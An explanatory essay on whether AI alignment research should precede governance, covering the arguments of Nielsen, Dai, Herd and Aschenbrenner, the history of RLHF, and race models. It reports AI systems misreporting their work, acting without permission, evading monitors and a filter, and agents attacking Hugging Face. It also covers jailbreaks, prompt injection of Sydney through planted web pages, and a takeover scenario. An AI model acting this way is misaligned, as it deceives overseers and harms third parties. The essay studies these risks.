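# Sequencing AI alignment research and the governance of controllable AI

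## Alignment, governance and the order in which they might come

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what people want from them. AI governance covers the laws, treaties, company policies and institutions that determine who may build such systems and what they may do with them. Sequencing is the question of whether progress in one field should wait for progress in the other.

Alignment research and governance address partly different dangers, so the order in which they succeed may matter. Alignment research addresses the danger that an AI system acts against the people who run it. Governance must also address misuse by those people, because a government or company whose AI obeys perfectly can use it to attack a rival, watch a population or seize power. If alignment research succeeded before anyone had agreed on who may use such systems and for what, one reason to develop AI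 slowly would disappear while the dangers of misuse remained.

### Intent alignment and controllable AI

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses "alignment" narrowly, to mean that an AI is trying to do what you want it to do. He called this "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about research into catastrophic risks from AI.

The word "trying" separates motive from skill. An assistant that misreads an instruction, sends a file to the wrong address or overlooks a side effect is still intent-aligned if it was trying to do what its operator wanted. An assistant that notices it has sent the wrong file and reports that everything went well has a different problem, which more knowledge would not fix. The operator is whoever directs the system, which may be a person, a company or a ministry. The definition puts no condition on what the operator wants, so an AI that does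 its best to help a burglar is intent-aligned with the burglar.

The definition is loose in one respect, because nobody has a settled way to establish what a machine is trying to do. The goal engineers trained it on is a poor guide. Similarly, evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet few people try to have as many children as possible.

Controllable AI is AI that its operators can reliably direct, correct and stop. Successful intent alignment would produce it. Engineers also try to restrain AI systems from the outside, by cutting them off from the internet or monitoring them with other software, but these methods are less secure. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of its GPT-6 Astra model, calls alignment the "primary lever" against misbehaviour and monitoring an additional layer. It also reports that Astra could sometimes get past internal monitors when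 testers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage.

Aligning AI with the values of humanity as a whole is a larger task than aligning it with an operator's intent. People disagree about values, so somebody would have to decide whose values count, how to resolve conflicts between them and which procedure is final before engineers could build the answer into a machine. The two tasks can also conflict. If an operator ordered it to rig an election, a perfectly intent-aligned system would try to do so, but a system that served everybody would have to refuse. For this reason, some writers want developers to skip intent alignment and aim for systems that resist capture by any one person. Others reply that intent alignment is the sensible place to begin, because a system that sincerely tries to help its operators could also help them work out what they value.

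### Races and the danger to the racer

A race is competition in which each developer or state gives up safety for speed because it fears being second. Two companies might each want to spend six more months testing their next model. If only one does, it loses customers, investors and staff to the other. Both can see this, so both release less well tested models early, and neither gains a lead. States compete for military as well as commercial advantage, and they find second place harder to accept than companies do.

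A developer that skimps on alignment endangers itself as well as others, unlike a factory that pollutes a river and mostly harms people downstream. The AI system runs on the developer's own computers and can mislead its staff. In the worst case, the result is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators and nobody can stop them. A company or government that loses control of its AI gains nothing by finishing first, so even an entirely selfish competitor has some reason to slow down. The strength of that reason depends on whether the competitor believes in the danger and notices the signs of it.

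OpenAI gave an example of this kind of restraint in September 2026. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to handle more complex tasks without human help. According to Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which assess whether a system follows human intent. It deceived more than its predecessor, at times failing to disclose accurately what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*,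 2026).

Such behaviour had recently led to incidents at OpenAI. During a cybersecurity test that summer, hundreds of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Another agent got round an internet filter to talk to a public chatbot. These incidents fell short of loss of control because OpenAI could still intervene. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), it paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access.

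The decision put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, since Anthropic, its main rival, released a new model on the day the news broke. Major developers rarely shelve a model on safety grounds, as Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes. But safety was probably not OpenAI's only motive. A model that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, and the company was facing a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents and a request by Florida's attorney general for an injunction against new releases.

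The restraint also applied only to the release. Asianet Newsable reported that OpenAI would keep the underlying model and train it further. Less than two months later, in November, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI as saying that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. A similar fault had helped keep GPT-6.1 off the market.

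### If the model had passed

Suppose that GPT-6.1 Astra had passed its alignment tests, and that a customer then wanted it to plan a break-in on an electricity company's network. OpenAI would have learned from the tests that the model follows human intent, but not whether that intent was harmless. A model that stays on task and reports honestly is more useful to criminals as well as to legitimate users. The barriers that would have held the model back have little to do with whether it obeys.

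OpenAI's own safeguards come first. The company trains its models to refuse harmful requests. It says in *Path to Astra* that its monitoring can stop potentially unauthorised activity and that it would at first limit the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers. A model that refuses a customer because OpenAI wants it to is aligned with OpenAI rather than with the customer.

A model's resistance to misuse can also change without a similar change in its alignment. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 had become easier to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring its restrictions, though its alignment results had stayed about the same. The company responded by adjusting the point at which the model refuses high-risk requests. OpenAI can raise or lower all of these barriers as it chooses, so they do little to restrain the company itself.

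Developers negotiate usage limits with large customers, especially governments. In early 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply AI for classified work to the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. OpenAI (2026) ruled out three uses: mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons systems, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" schemes. The contract, as quoted in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, allows the department to use the system for "all lawful purposes", subject to operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. OpenAI also keeps the models on cloud servers and runs the safety software itself, which it says lets it check independently that nobody crosses these limits.

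Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* disputed OpenAI's claim that the deal rules out mass domestic surveillance, calling it "misleading at best". The Pentagon had just designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to stop working with it, and OpenAI said it held the same red lines as Anthropic on surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. A supplier's conditions constrain a customer less when the customer can turn to another supplier, and they don't constrain a government that has built a capable model of its own.

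### Three kinds of agreement and three orders

Proposals for binding developers and governments fall into three kinds. A use agreement sets out what controllable AI may be used for. A nonproliferation agreement limits who may build or hold the most capable systems. A power-sharing agreement divides control of advanced AI, or the gains from it, between those who win a race to build it and those who do not.

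People who want such agreements disagree about when they have to be in place.

Governance first means reaching agreements before alignment research makes much more progress. Its proponents argue that alignment speeds up races by removing a danger that makes competitors careful. They think states and companies should settle the rules while they still share that danger and before anyone has an obedient system that would be hard to give up.

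Pairing ties alignment research and governance together so that neither gets far ahead. For instance, developers might accept limits on use as they gain better methods of control, or a pause in development might end only when both technical and political conditions are met. Pairing avoids a long wait for one before work on the other can proceed, but someone has to enforce the link.

Alignment first means that researchers continue alignment work without waiting for an agreement on how AI will be governed. Some supporters regard loss of control as the greater danger. Others doubt that a useful agreement will come in time, or expect governments to find it easier to make promises about AI once they can control it. Many supporters also want an agreement.

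People who argue about "sequencing" alignment and governance do not always mean the same thing. They may mean the order in which results arrive, such as whether a treaty is in force before controllable AI exists. They may also mean the order in which people spend effort, such as where a funder puts the next million dollars or which field a young researcher enters. Somebody who wants a treaty to arrive first can still fund alignment research today, because the research may take longer than the negotiations. Somebody who wants controllable AI as early as possible may fund treaty lawyers, if companies are already paying for alignment and nobody is paying for the lawyers.

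Alignment can arrive before governance even if nobody gives it priority. Suppose, for illustration, that negotiators need eight years to conclude an agreement, researchers need five years to make AI controllable, and AI powerful enough to upset the balance between states arrives in year seven. If both groups start today with equal budgets, the researchers finish three years before the negotiators, and between years seven and eight the world has powerful AI that is controllable but subject to no agreement. If the researchers instead wait three years so that they don't finish first, the powerful AI of year seven is neither controllable nor subject to an agreement.

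The comparison changes if progress on alignment affects when powerful AI arrives. If early success in alignment leads developers to go faster and powerful AI arrives in year five, the period without an agreement grows from one year to three. If unsolved alignment makes developers wait until year nine, the delay does no harm, because the agreement and the control methods are both ready in year eight.

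### What could go wrong on either side

If alignment succeeds before there are agreements on governing controllable AI, it may arm a rival state or a would-be autocrat. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and officials who could refuse an order, and a coup fails if enough of them do. Intent-aligned AI that could do their work would not refuse, even if the order were unconstitutional. It could also make a dictatorship more durable by running surveillance that would otherwise need a large and possibly disloyal staff. In a conflict between states, the side with obedient and much more capable AI might win without facing a credible threat of retaliation.

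Several states with controllable AI might keep each other in check, as nuclear powers do. But deterrence works better when everyone can see that someone has crossed a line, and a campaign of hacking, sabotage and propaganda is much easier to deny than a nuclear explosion.

The risk that operators misuse obedient AI also lasts as long as the systems exist, because a careful operator can change its mind or hand control to a careless one. The risk that AI turns on its operators, by contrast, should fall sharply once researchers know how to align it and developers apply their methods.

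Agreements cannot replace alignment, because a treaty binds only the governments and companies that sign it. If an AI system pursues its own goals and nobody can stop it, its operators' promises to use it only for medicine or to share the profits make no difference. A nonproliferation agreement reduces the number of laboratories where such an accident could start, and any agreement that slows development gives researchers more time to find methods of control. The remaining laboratories would still need those methods before they built a system too capable for them to shut down.

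## The claim that alignment research removes a reason for caution

Several writers on AI risk have made some version of the argument that alignment research removes a reason for caution. It has four premises:

1. Developers put off deploying powerful AI while they cannot align it.
2. Progress on alignment shortens the delay.
3. The dangers that alignment leaves in place, such as misuse, war and the seizure of power, do not delay deployment by themselves.
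4. Those dangers are large.

If all four hold, progress on alignment alone can raise total risk, because it lowers one danger and brings the others closer. Whether it does depends on the size of each effect. Suppose developers deploy a powerful system in three years with a 10% chance of losing control of it. Governments use those years to cut the risk of catastrophe from misuse and conflict from 20% to 8%, or four percentage points a year. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 17%.

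Suppose that alignment research cuts the chance of losing control to 4%, but developers respond by deploying at once. The risk from misuse and conflict is still 20%, and the total risk rises to about 23%. If the same research brings deployment forward by only one year, the total falls to about 16%. With these figures, alignment research raises the total risk only if it speeds up deployment by more than about 17 months.

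### Obedient systems in many hands

In *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction*, Nay (2022) argues that existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) is higher if researchers solve intent alignment before "societal" alignment. A societally aligned AI would follow shared values that people settle through democratic procedures and keep up to date.

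Nay argues that people want incompatible things, so if many of them have an AI that pursues their own intentions with superhuman skill, the AI systems will have incompatible aims too. The systems will act on those aims faster than courts, parliaments and diplomats can settle the disputes. Nay doesn't think an AI could act as judge, because people accept a ruling only if they trust the procedure, and he thinks only procedures run by humans can earn that trust. The owners of intent-aligned systems would also have a reason to obstruct societal alignment later, since it would take away power they had just gained.

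One reader objected that intent alignment already includes alignment with society, because almost every request implies that the AI should not disrupt society. Nay replied that many people want to disrupt it. A harder problem for Nay is that engineers must be able to make an AI follow anything at all before they can make it follow democratically chosen values, and much of that skill would serve a private owner equally well.

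Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, came to a similar worry in 2024 by considering how the technology would spread. He expects the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, to take orders from its makers. He argues that the people in charge of such projects like power, and that an AI that follows instructions is probably easier to build than one with good values. Its makers can also correct mistakes by giving it new instructions.

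The first project to succeed could in principle use its AGI to stop all the others, but Herd doubts it would. He expects AI to improve fairly gradually, so the first AGI would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking and then watch the whole world for new ones. The attempt might fail or set off a nuclear war, and the people in charge might not dare to make it. More and more groups would therefore get an AGI that can improve itself. Sooner or later one of them would tell its system to hide, grow more capable and take over. Herd thinks whoever does this first probably wins, which gives every owner a reason to do it before the others.

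Faster development plays little part in either version, since Nay and Herd would worry about obedient AI even if alignment research didn't change when it arrived. Herd believes researchers can solve the technical problem, and he wrote that he was unsure whether to keep helping them until he better understood what would follow. After discussing the scenario with others, he concluded that a handful of governments might coexist with such systems for a while, but not indefinitely.

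### Products that sell and problems that leaders miss

Speed matters much more in the version of the claim in *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025), which Michael Nielsen gave as a talk in April and extended with a postscript in June. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that outperforms people at virtually any cognitive task. Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, fears that it would help people find cheap ways to kill most of humanity, such as an engineered virus. He calls these "recipes for ruin", and it matters little to him whether a person or a rogue machine uses one.

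Nielsen grants that alignment researchers reduce some risks, but he thinks they also make ASI easier to develop commercially, because customers, governments and the press tolerate systems that behave well. Companies therefore pay for alignment without anyone urging them to, which is why he calls it market-supplied safety. Few companies profit from keeping recipes for ruin out of circulation, so that work stays short of money and people. He compares the field to a swimmer with weak arms who does nothing but lift weights, which helps up to a point and then makes the swimmer worse.

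He also doubts that the good behaviour will last once the technology spreads, because military agencies will want versions without the restrictions and other people will remove them. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues, who made a freely available model far more helpful to somebody seeking a pandemic virus by spending only a few hundred dollars on further training.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, published another version of this claim in November 2025. He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can recognise it, and expects them to hold back an AI system while such a problem looks unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders would probably deploy the system even with the problem unsolved. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward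 and leaves less time for the illegible ones, so Dai thinks work on highly legible problems may do little good or even some harm.

In Dai's version, the remaining danger may be another flaw in the AI rather than a malicious owner. He does not conclude that people should stop doing safety work. He thinks the most valuable thing they can do is make neglected problems legible, because leaders who recognise a problem will wait for a solution. By his reasoning, successfully explaining an illegible problem is almost as good as solving it. He does suggest that researchers consider moving to another problem once leaders understand the one they are working on.

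### Solving alignment in order to win

In *Want to win the AGI race?* (2023), Aschenbrenner agreed that unsolved alignment would hold up deployment but drew the opposite conclusion. He wanted the United States to reach AGI before China, which he feared would use it to spread authoritarian rule. He advised anyone who wanted to win the race to invest much more in alignment.

Aschenbrenner expected the public to react to AGI as it had to covid. In February 2020 few people were paying attention, and a few weeks later America was in lockdown. He thought company boards, regulators and security officials would be similarly alarmed, and would refuse to let anyone deploy a superhuman system whose makers could say only that it would "probably not" go wrong. A developer with a solution that convinced nearly everybody could go ahead. He argued that alignment would be enormously valuable commercially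 even if this barrier had only a 50% chance of arising.

Aschenbrenner and Nielsen thus make nearly the same prediction about speed but disagree about whether earlier deployment is good. Aschenbrenner counts it as a gain because he compares it with a world in which China deploys first. He says much less about what the American winner might do with the system, or what happens if China takes the same advice. If both countries solved alignment at about the same time, both could go faster without either gaining a lead.

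### Whether developers wait for alignment

Many who responded to Dai doubted his assumption that leaders stop for problems they can see. One pointed out that the Pentagon had announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competitive pressure to make leaders deploy a system even if researchers had shown them a 20% chance of catastrophe. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, had thought it absurd that anybody would be allowed to deploy a system with a 10% chance of destroying humanity.

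If the doubters are right that developers would deploy on the same day whether or not they had solved a problem, the argument against alignment research largely fails. Solving the problem would make their systems less dangerous without speeding up deployment.

The pauses of 2026 are evidence that leaders sometimes halt for known problems. For two weeks that summer, OpenAI stopped the training that prepares its latest models for deployment, according to its *Path to Astra*, and it later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. But OpenAI took its most drastic steps after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and it resumed work once it had contained its systems, without solving the underlying problem. Less than two months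 after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a similar fault in how it reported its work. Unsolved alignment problems have so far delayed AI by weeks or a few months, so progress on alignment could remove only that much delay, though the delay might grow as systems become more dangerous.

Nielsen's version of the claim does not depend on leaders being afraid. A system that ignores instructions or insults customers is hard to sell, so a company has to fix it before making money from it. This makes it more plausible that unsolved alignment delays deployment, but it also reduces the effect of any one researcher. If companies would pay somebody to solve the problem anyway, a volunteer who helps them adds little speed or safety.

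### Whether progress brings deployment forward

Christiano debated this point with another AI researcher, Andrew Critch, in a discussion of research on keeping AI systems reliable in situations unlike those in their training. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Critch expected progress in this field to go mostly into deploying AI faster. Christiano replied that Critch seemed to assume that companies deploy a system as soon as it reaches a fixed level of reliability. On that assumption, better research lets companies deploy sooner without making the deployed system more reliable.

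Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together, for example by deploying when reliability and speed add up to some total. The two rules can give different results, but they agree in some cases. Suppose a system scores 4 for reliability and 3 for speed, and each score rises by one point a year. A company that waits for a reliability of 6 and a company that waits for a combined score of 11 would both deploy in two years, with a reliability of 6.

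If a breakthrough adds two points to reliability today, the first company deploys immediately with a reliability of 6, so its customers get the system two years sooner, but the system is no safer. The second company still needs two more points in total and deploys after one year with a reliability of 7 and a speed of 4. In its case, half of the research's benefit goes into an earlier date and half into a safer but slower product.

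Critch answered that reliability dominates real deployment decisions so strongly that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct. He thought such research contributed little directly to human survival, but he did not want people to fear it on the grounds that it might bring powerful AI closer. OpenAI's decisions in 2026 fit neither rule neatly. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra suggests a minimum standard, but releasing GPT-6.2 Astra with a similar fault suggests that the company was willing to trade one quality for another.

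### How much the other dangers slow developers

Some of the dangers that alignment doesn't remove already slow developers down. For example, OpenAI limited Astra's cybersecurity functions as a precaution against misuse. Aschenbrenner expected the public to be frightened by demonstrations of AI designing a bioweapon or by criminals using it to hack a bank, as well as by systems that escape control.

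These restraints work best where the developer would share the harm or the blame. A company has good reason to stop a customer from using its model to black out a city. But the danger of a coup gives no reason to wait to a leader who wants to use obedient AI to stay in power. The claim that the remaining dangers cause no delay is therefore most convincing for the seizure of power and weaker for crime and terrorism. Dai's version of the claim is true by definition, since leaders cannot wait for the solution to a problem they do not recognise.

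Nielsen gives a further reason to doubt that society would slow down in time. People usually allow an innovation and deal with its problems as they appear. He accepts that this has worked well for thousands of technologies and will work for AI in the short term. But he thinks that success, together with new medicines and materials, will make people who warn of catastrophe look wrong. He expects ASI to improve too fast for institutions to catch up afterwards.

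### How large the other dangers are

Nobody has a good way to measure the dangers that would remain after alignment. Nielsen concedes that the case for existential risk rests partly on toy models. He describes a long exchange with an acquaintance who thought recipes for ruin were extremely unlikely. Neither could prove his instinct right.

Readers raised a more specific objection to Herd's scenario. If the first attacker wins, the first project to build AGI could stop all its rivals, and the technology would never spread. If the first project cannot stop its rivals, a later attacker probably cannot either. One answer is that an attack may be possible but bloody, so decent leaders might put it off until somebody worse carries it out. Other readers doubted that attackers have such a large advantage outside biotechnology, or expected superhuman advisers to warn their owners that a war would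 be ruinous for everybody.

Researchers also disagree about how these dangers compare with loss of control. Critch thought existential catastrophe was most likely to come from problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or makers. He argued that giving everyone a more powerful AI agent that works for them would not automatically make society healthier and might make it less stable. Christiano agreed that many important problems would remain, but thought there were ordinary ways to handle them. Firms and governments could use aligned AI too, and AI systems representing people could take part in markets and democracies.

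At the other extreme, some researchers believe that a sufficiently powerful AI built with present methods would seek power whatever goal its developers gave it. They consider the risks of obedient AI a distraction until somebody can build one. In the illustration above, they would put the chance of losing control far above 10%, so only a much greater speed-up would outweigh a reduction in that chance.

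### Whether the conclusion follows

Even someone who accepts all four premises may hesitate to call an improvement in safety harmful. One of Dai's readers was wary of the argument because it follows a general pattern, in which someone makes a clear improvement, others respond badly, and the arguer concludes that nobody should have made the improvement. He wrote that the standard reply is that "good things are good", and that a more sophisticated one is to work on fixing the bad response.

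Dai answered that AI companies could defend their own research in the same way, since everybody wants AI that is both capable and safe, and a more capable system also does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it. The reader had a fair reply, which is that capability researchers build the dangerous thing itself. Still, Dai is right that the slogan cannot settle the matter. It is more useful as a reminder that the benefits of alignment research are more certain than the harms. Researchers can test whether a method stops an AI from deceiving its users, but estimates of the harm depend on guesses about how leaders and their rivals will react.

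Christiano has a different objection, which is that researchers have to work on easy problems before they can solve hard ones. Learning to align today's systems may be the only way to get the tools and skills for aligning much more capable ones. In Dai's terms, researchers may have to solve a legible problem, which leaders already recognise, before they can solve one that leaders don't. He accepts that this could justify some work on legible problems, but he would first ask how strong the dependence is, and whether some even more obscure problems would be safer and more valuable to work on.

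### The case of reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known example of alignment research that also made a product successful. Christiano began promoting the underlying idea in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017.

A language model is first trained to predict how internet text will continue. If a user asks it a question, it may reply with more questions or an insult, since web pages contain plenty of both. To change this, engineers ask people to compare several of the model's answers and mark the better ones. They use these judgements to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Then they repeatedly adjust the language model so that it gives more of the answers the reward model scores highly. The method rewards whatever the judges like, and the company chooses the judges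 and their instructions.

Christiano wanted RLHF to be a foundation for work on a harder problem, that of AI actions too complicated for people to judge. He writes in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to had no interest in this problem because they thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He hoped that a working version of RLHF would persuade them to study the problem and possible remedies, such as giving the human judges AI assistants. His colleagues at OpenAI finished a first project with language models in 2019, and the company later put the method into its products.

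OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, and by January 2023 it had about 100 million monthly users, according to a UBS estimate reported by Reuters. Nielsen thinks RLHF was crucial to the launch because earlier chatbots had often been offensive, and RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough for users, government and the media. Its success then helped to start a heavily funded race towards ASI. He expects this to happen again, as better alignment methods keep more powerful systems acceptable to society and so attractive to buyers.

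#### Christiano's defence

Christiano published his defence in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out. He argued that RLHF mattered little to profits at the time because engineers could have got nearly the same result by training a model to imitate good examples, and that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. His wild guess was that his own work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

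He also disliked the idea of slowing AI by keeping it bad at what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones. People would underestimate AI for longer, he argued, and progress would be more abrupt once they noticed their mistake. He expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous, so he thought such a delay would be much less valuable.

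RLHF may also hide faults, because a model can learn to give wrong answers that look good to the judges. Some of Dai's readers saw this as the main harm, since the legible problem disappears while the illegible one gets worse. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF when they want to see the faults. He also thought RLHF made it easier to produce realistic examples of an AI misleading its overseers. He expected that without RLHF, companies would cover the same faults with cruder methods rather than look for deeper solutions.

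#### Days, weeks or months

A critic in the discussion of the essay estimated that ChatGPT had caused about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of the effect to RLHF. Christiano at first found the figure unreasonable, but the two then discovered that they had been measuring different things. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which made $10 billion an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano was probably happy to accept that.

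They still disagreed about how much the new money sped up AI. Christiano guessed that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the money went more directly towards AGI and brought less careful companies into the field. If RLHF accounted for half of the critic's figure, it brought powerful AI forward by four to eight weeks. Christiano put RLHF's effect close to zero, because he thought ChatGPT would have done about as well if OpenAI had trained it on good examples of conversation.

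These guesses are all well below the 17 months that made alignment research harmful in the illustration at the start. But the illustration's figures are invented, and RLHF is only one technique. If Nielsen is right that each new alignment method has a similar effect, the speed-ups could add up.

#### What nobody can know about the counterfactual

OpenAI changed several things at once with ChatGPT. It was free and easy to use, worked as a conversational assistant instead of a tool for developers, and ran on a better model than the GPT-3 of 2020. Any of these changes could explain much of its popularity.

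Two earlier OpenAI models allow a fairer comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on examples written by people and on the model's own highly rated answers. It used RLHF for text-davinci-003, which came out a few days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed real but modest gains, while another commenter found ChatGPT far better at dialogue than text-davinci-002. But OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two models, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF.

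Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, seemed to offer another test in early 2023. It became notorious for aggressive replies, and some people guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Christiano's critic concluded that a chatbot without RLHF was not a viable product. Others blamed poor training data, pointing out that Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Sydney could also search the web, and users exploited this by planting pages for it to find.

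Whether someone else would soon have developed RLHF is just as uncertain. Christiano thought that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have developed it or something equally good. His critic replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if anyone had persuaded him that RLHF was speeding up commercial AI. The critic also pointed out that the only other ambitious laboratory with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, much of whose staff had come from OpenAI. This left no independent group whose progress could show how long the rest of the industry would have taken.

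The same uncertainty affects the benefits. One reader argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work was at best neutral. Christiano answered that doing things sooner is the main effect anyone has in science and engineering. But if RLHF would have arrived a year later without Christiano's team, the team gave both safety researchers and the industry an extra year with it.

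ChatGPT also drew attention to the dangers of AI. Aschenbrenner noted in 2023 that Sydney had been on the front page of the *New York Times* and that American senators were getting scared, whereas six months earlier hardly anybody had been paying attention to AI. Christiano called ChatGPT a wake-up and thought having it a week earlier might even have been good.

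## What models of AI races say about cheaper safety

Christiano and Critch were discussing how a single company decides when to deploy. A rival changes the decision, because a company with a better safety method can get ahead by deploying a more powerful system at the same risk as before. Economists and political scientists have modeled this choice mathematically. Their conclusions differ on how much of the benefit of better safety survives competition, mostly because they make different assumptions about what firms can win and what firms can observe about each other.

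### A constructed example with two firms

The mechanism is easiest to see in a constructed example, which has invented numbers and describes no real company. Two firms compete to sell the most capable AI system. One chooses a performance level p and the other a level q, both between 0 and 1. The first firm wins the market with probability p/(p + q), so a firm with twice its rival's performance wins two times in three. The winner's system then fails with probability kp. The number k measures how dangerous performance is, and safety research lowers it. A firm earns 1 if it wins and its system works, and otherwise nothing. The first firm's expected payoff is therefore

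p/(p + q) × (1 − kp).

To find its best choice, take the derivative with respect to p while holding q fixed, and set it to zero:

q(1 − kp)/(p + q)² − kp/(p + q) = 0.

The first term is the gain from a better chance of winning, and the second is the loss from a greater chance of failure. In equilibrium, neither firm can do better by changing its own choice alone. Because the firms are identical, we can look for an equilibrium in which q = p. The equation then becomes (1 − kp)/(4p) = k/2, which simplifies to 1 − kp = 2kp, so kp = 1/3.

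The risk of failure is one third for any k of at least 1/3. Raising performance by 1% increases a firm's chance of winning by about 0.5% of its current value, so each firm raises performance until the added danger offsets that gain. If research makes performance less dangerous, both firms raise performance until the risk returns to one third. When k is below 1/3, they cannot raise performance that far, because p, the level of performance, cannot exceed 1.

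| Danger of performance (k) | Performance each firm chooses | Risk of failure | Risk of failure with performance capped at 0.4 | Total risk with misuse, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.42 | 33% | 32% | 36.1% |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 33% | 16% | 38.9% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 20% | 8% | 28% |

Halving k from 0.8 to 0.4 doubles performance and leaves the risk of failure unchanged. Halving it again reduces the risk, because both firms reach the maximum performance and can't use the rest of the improvement to raise it further.

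If both firms instead agree to cap their performance at 0.4, the first halving cuts the risk from 32% to 16%. Each firm's expected payoff is also higher, at 0.42 with the cap and 0.33 without it. But a firm that secretly raised its performance to 0.7 while its rival kept to the cap would earn 0.46, so somebody has to enforce the agreement.

The last column adds a danger that safety research does not reduce. Suppose that people misuse the winner's system to cause a catastrophe with probability 0.1p, and that the firms lose nothing from this, so they ignore it. The first halving of k then raises the total risk from 36.1% to 38.9%, because the risk of failure stays at a third while the misuse risk doubles with performance. The second halving lowers the total to 28%. In this example, safety research does harm if it succeeds only partially.

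### Risk compensation and the performance boundary

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first AI, which will be very powerful, and each can skimp on safety precautions to finish sooner. More teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also rises as the teams learn more about each other. Each team chooses its level of safety only once, so no team can respond to a rival's restraint with restraint of its own.

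*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) examines how a safety breakthrough affects an AI race. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Robert Trager, introduces the model with a hypothetical puzzle in which researchers discover how to align many AI systems with little loss of performance and tell every company and government, yet a few years later the systems on the market are as risky as before.

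The model centers on a curve showing the highest performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A breakthrough shifts the curve, so the company could become safer at the same performance or perform better at the same risk. Competitors push it toward better performance, and if they push hard enough, the breakthrough doesn't make the company any safer.

This is risk compensation, which means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. Modeling Cooperation gives seat belts and bicycle helmets as examples, and notes that compensation usually removes only part of the benefit. Competition, weak regulation and harms that fall on outsiders make it worse. In a book chapter on driver behaviour, Science Serving Society prefers the term "human behavior feedback", because "compensation" suggests a known cause and a narrower range of responses than road-safety researchers have found.

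The cause of the extra risk-taking does matter. *Beneficial safety decreases* (Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz 2010) describes people who misjudge risks and end up taking larger ones than they intended. A regulator can sometimes make such people better off by making their surroundings seem less safe, which resembles the idea that unsolved alignment keeps developers careful. But a regulator who took this approach with AI companies would have to assume that they misjudge the danger, whereas the two firms in the constructed example judge it correctly and still offset the whole benefit.

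#### When the benefit returns

A performance boundary is the point beyond which more capability is too costly to obtain. Companies that have reached it cannot trade extra safety for speed, so any safety improvement reduces risk. This happened in the constructed example when k fell to 0.2.

Modeling Cooperation concludes from this, oddly, that small safety improvements help most reliably when companies care little about safety, because such companies are already at the boundary. Fairly careful companies stay well below it and have room to speed up, so only the largest improvements are sure to help.

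The constructed example shows the same effect. Suppose that in a disaster each firm also suffers a loss equal to the value of the prize, whichever firm causes it. The risk is then one fifth instead of one third. It stays at one fifth as k falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and then to 0.2, while the firms' performance rises from 0.25 to 0.5 and then to 1. More careful firms need a larger improvement in safety before their risk falls, because they start further from the boundary.

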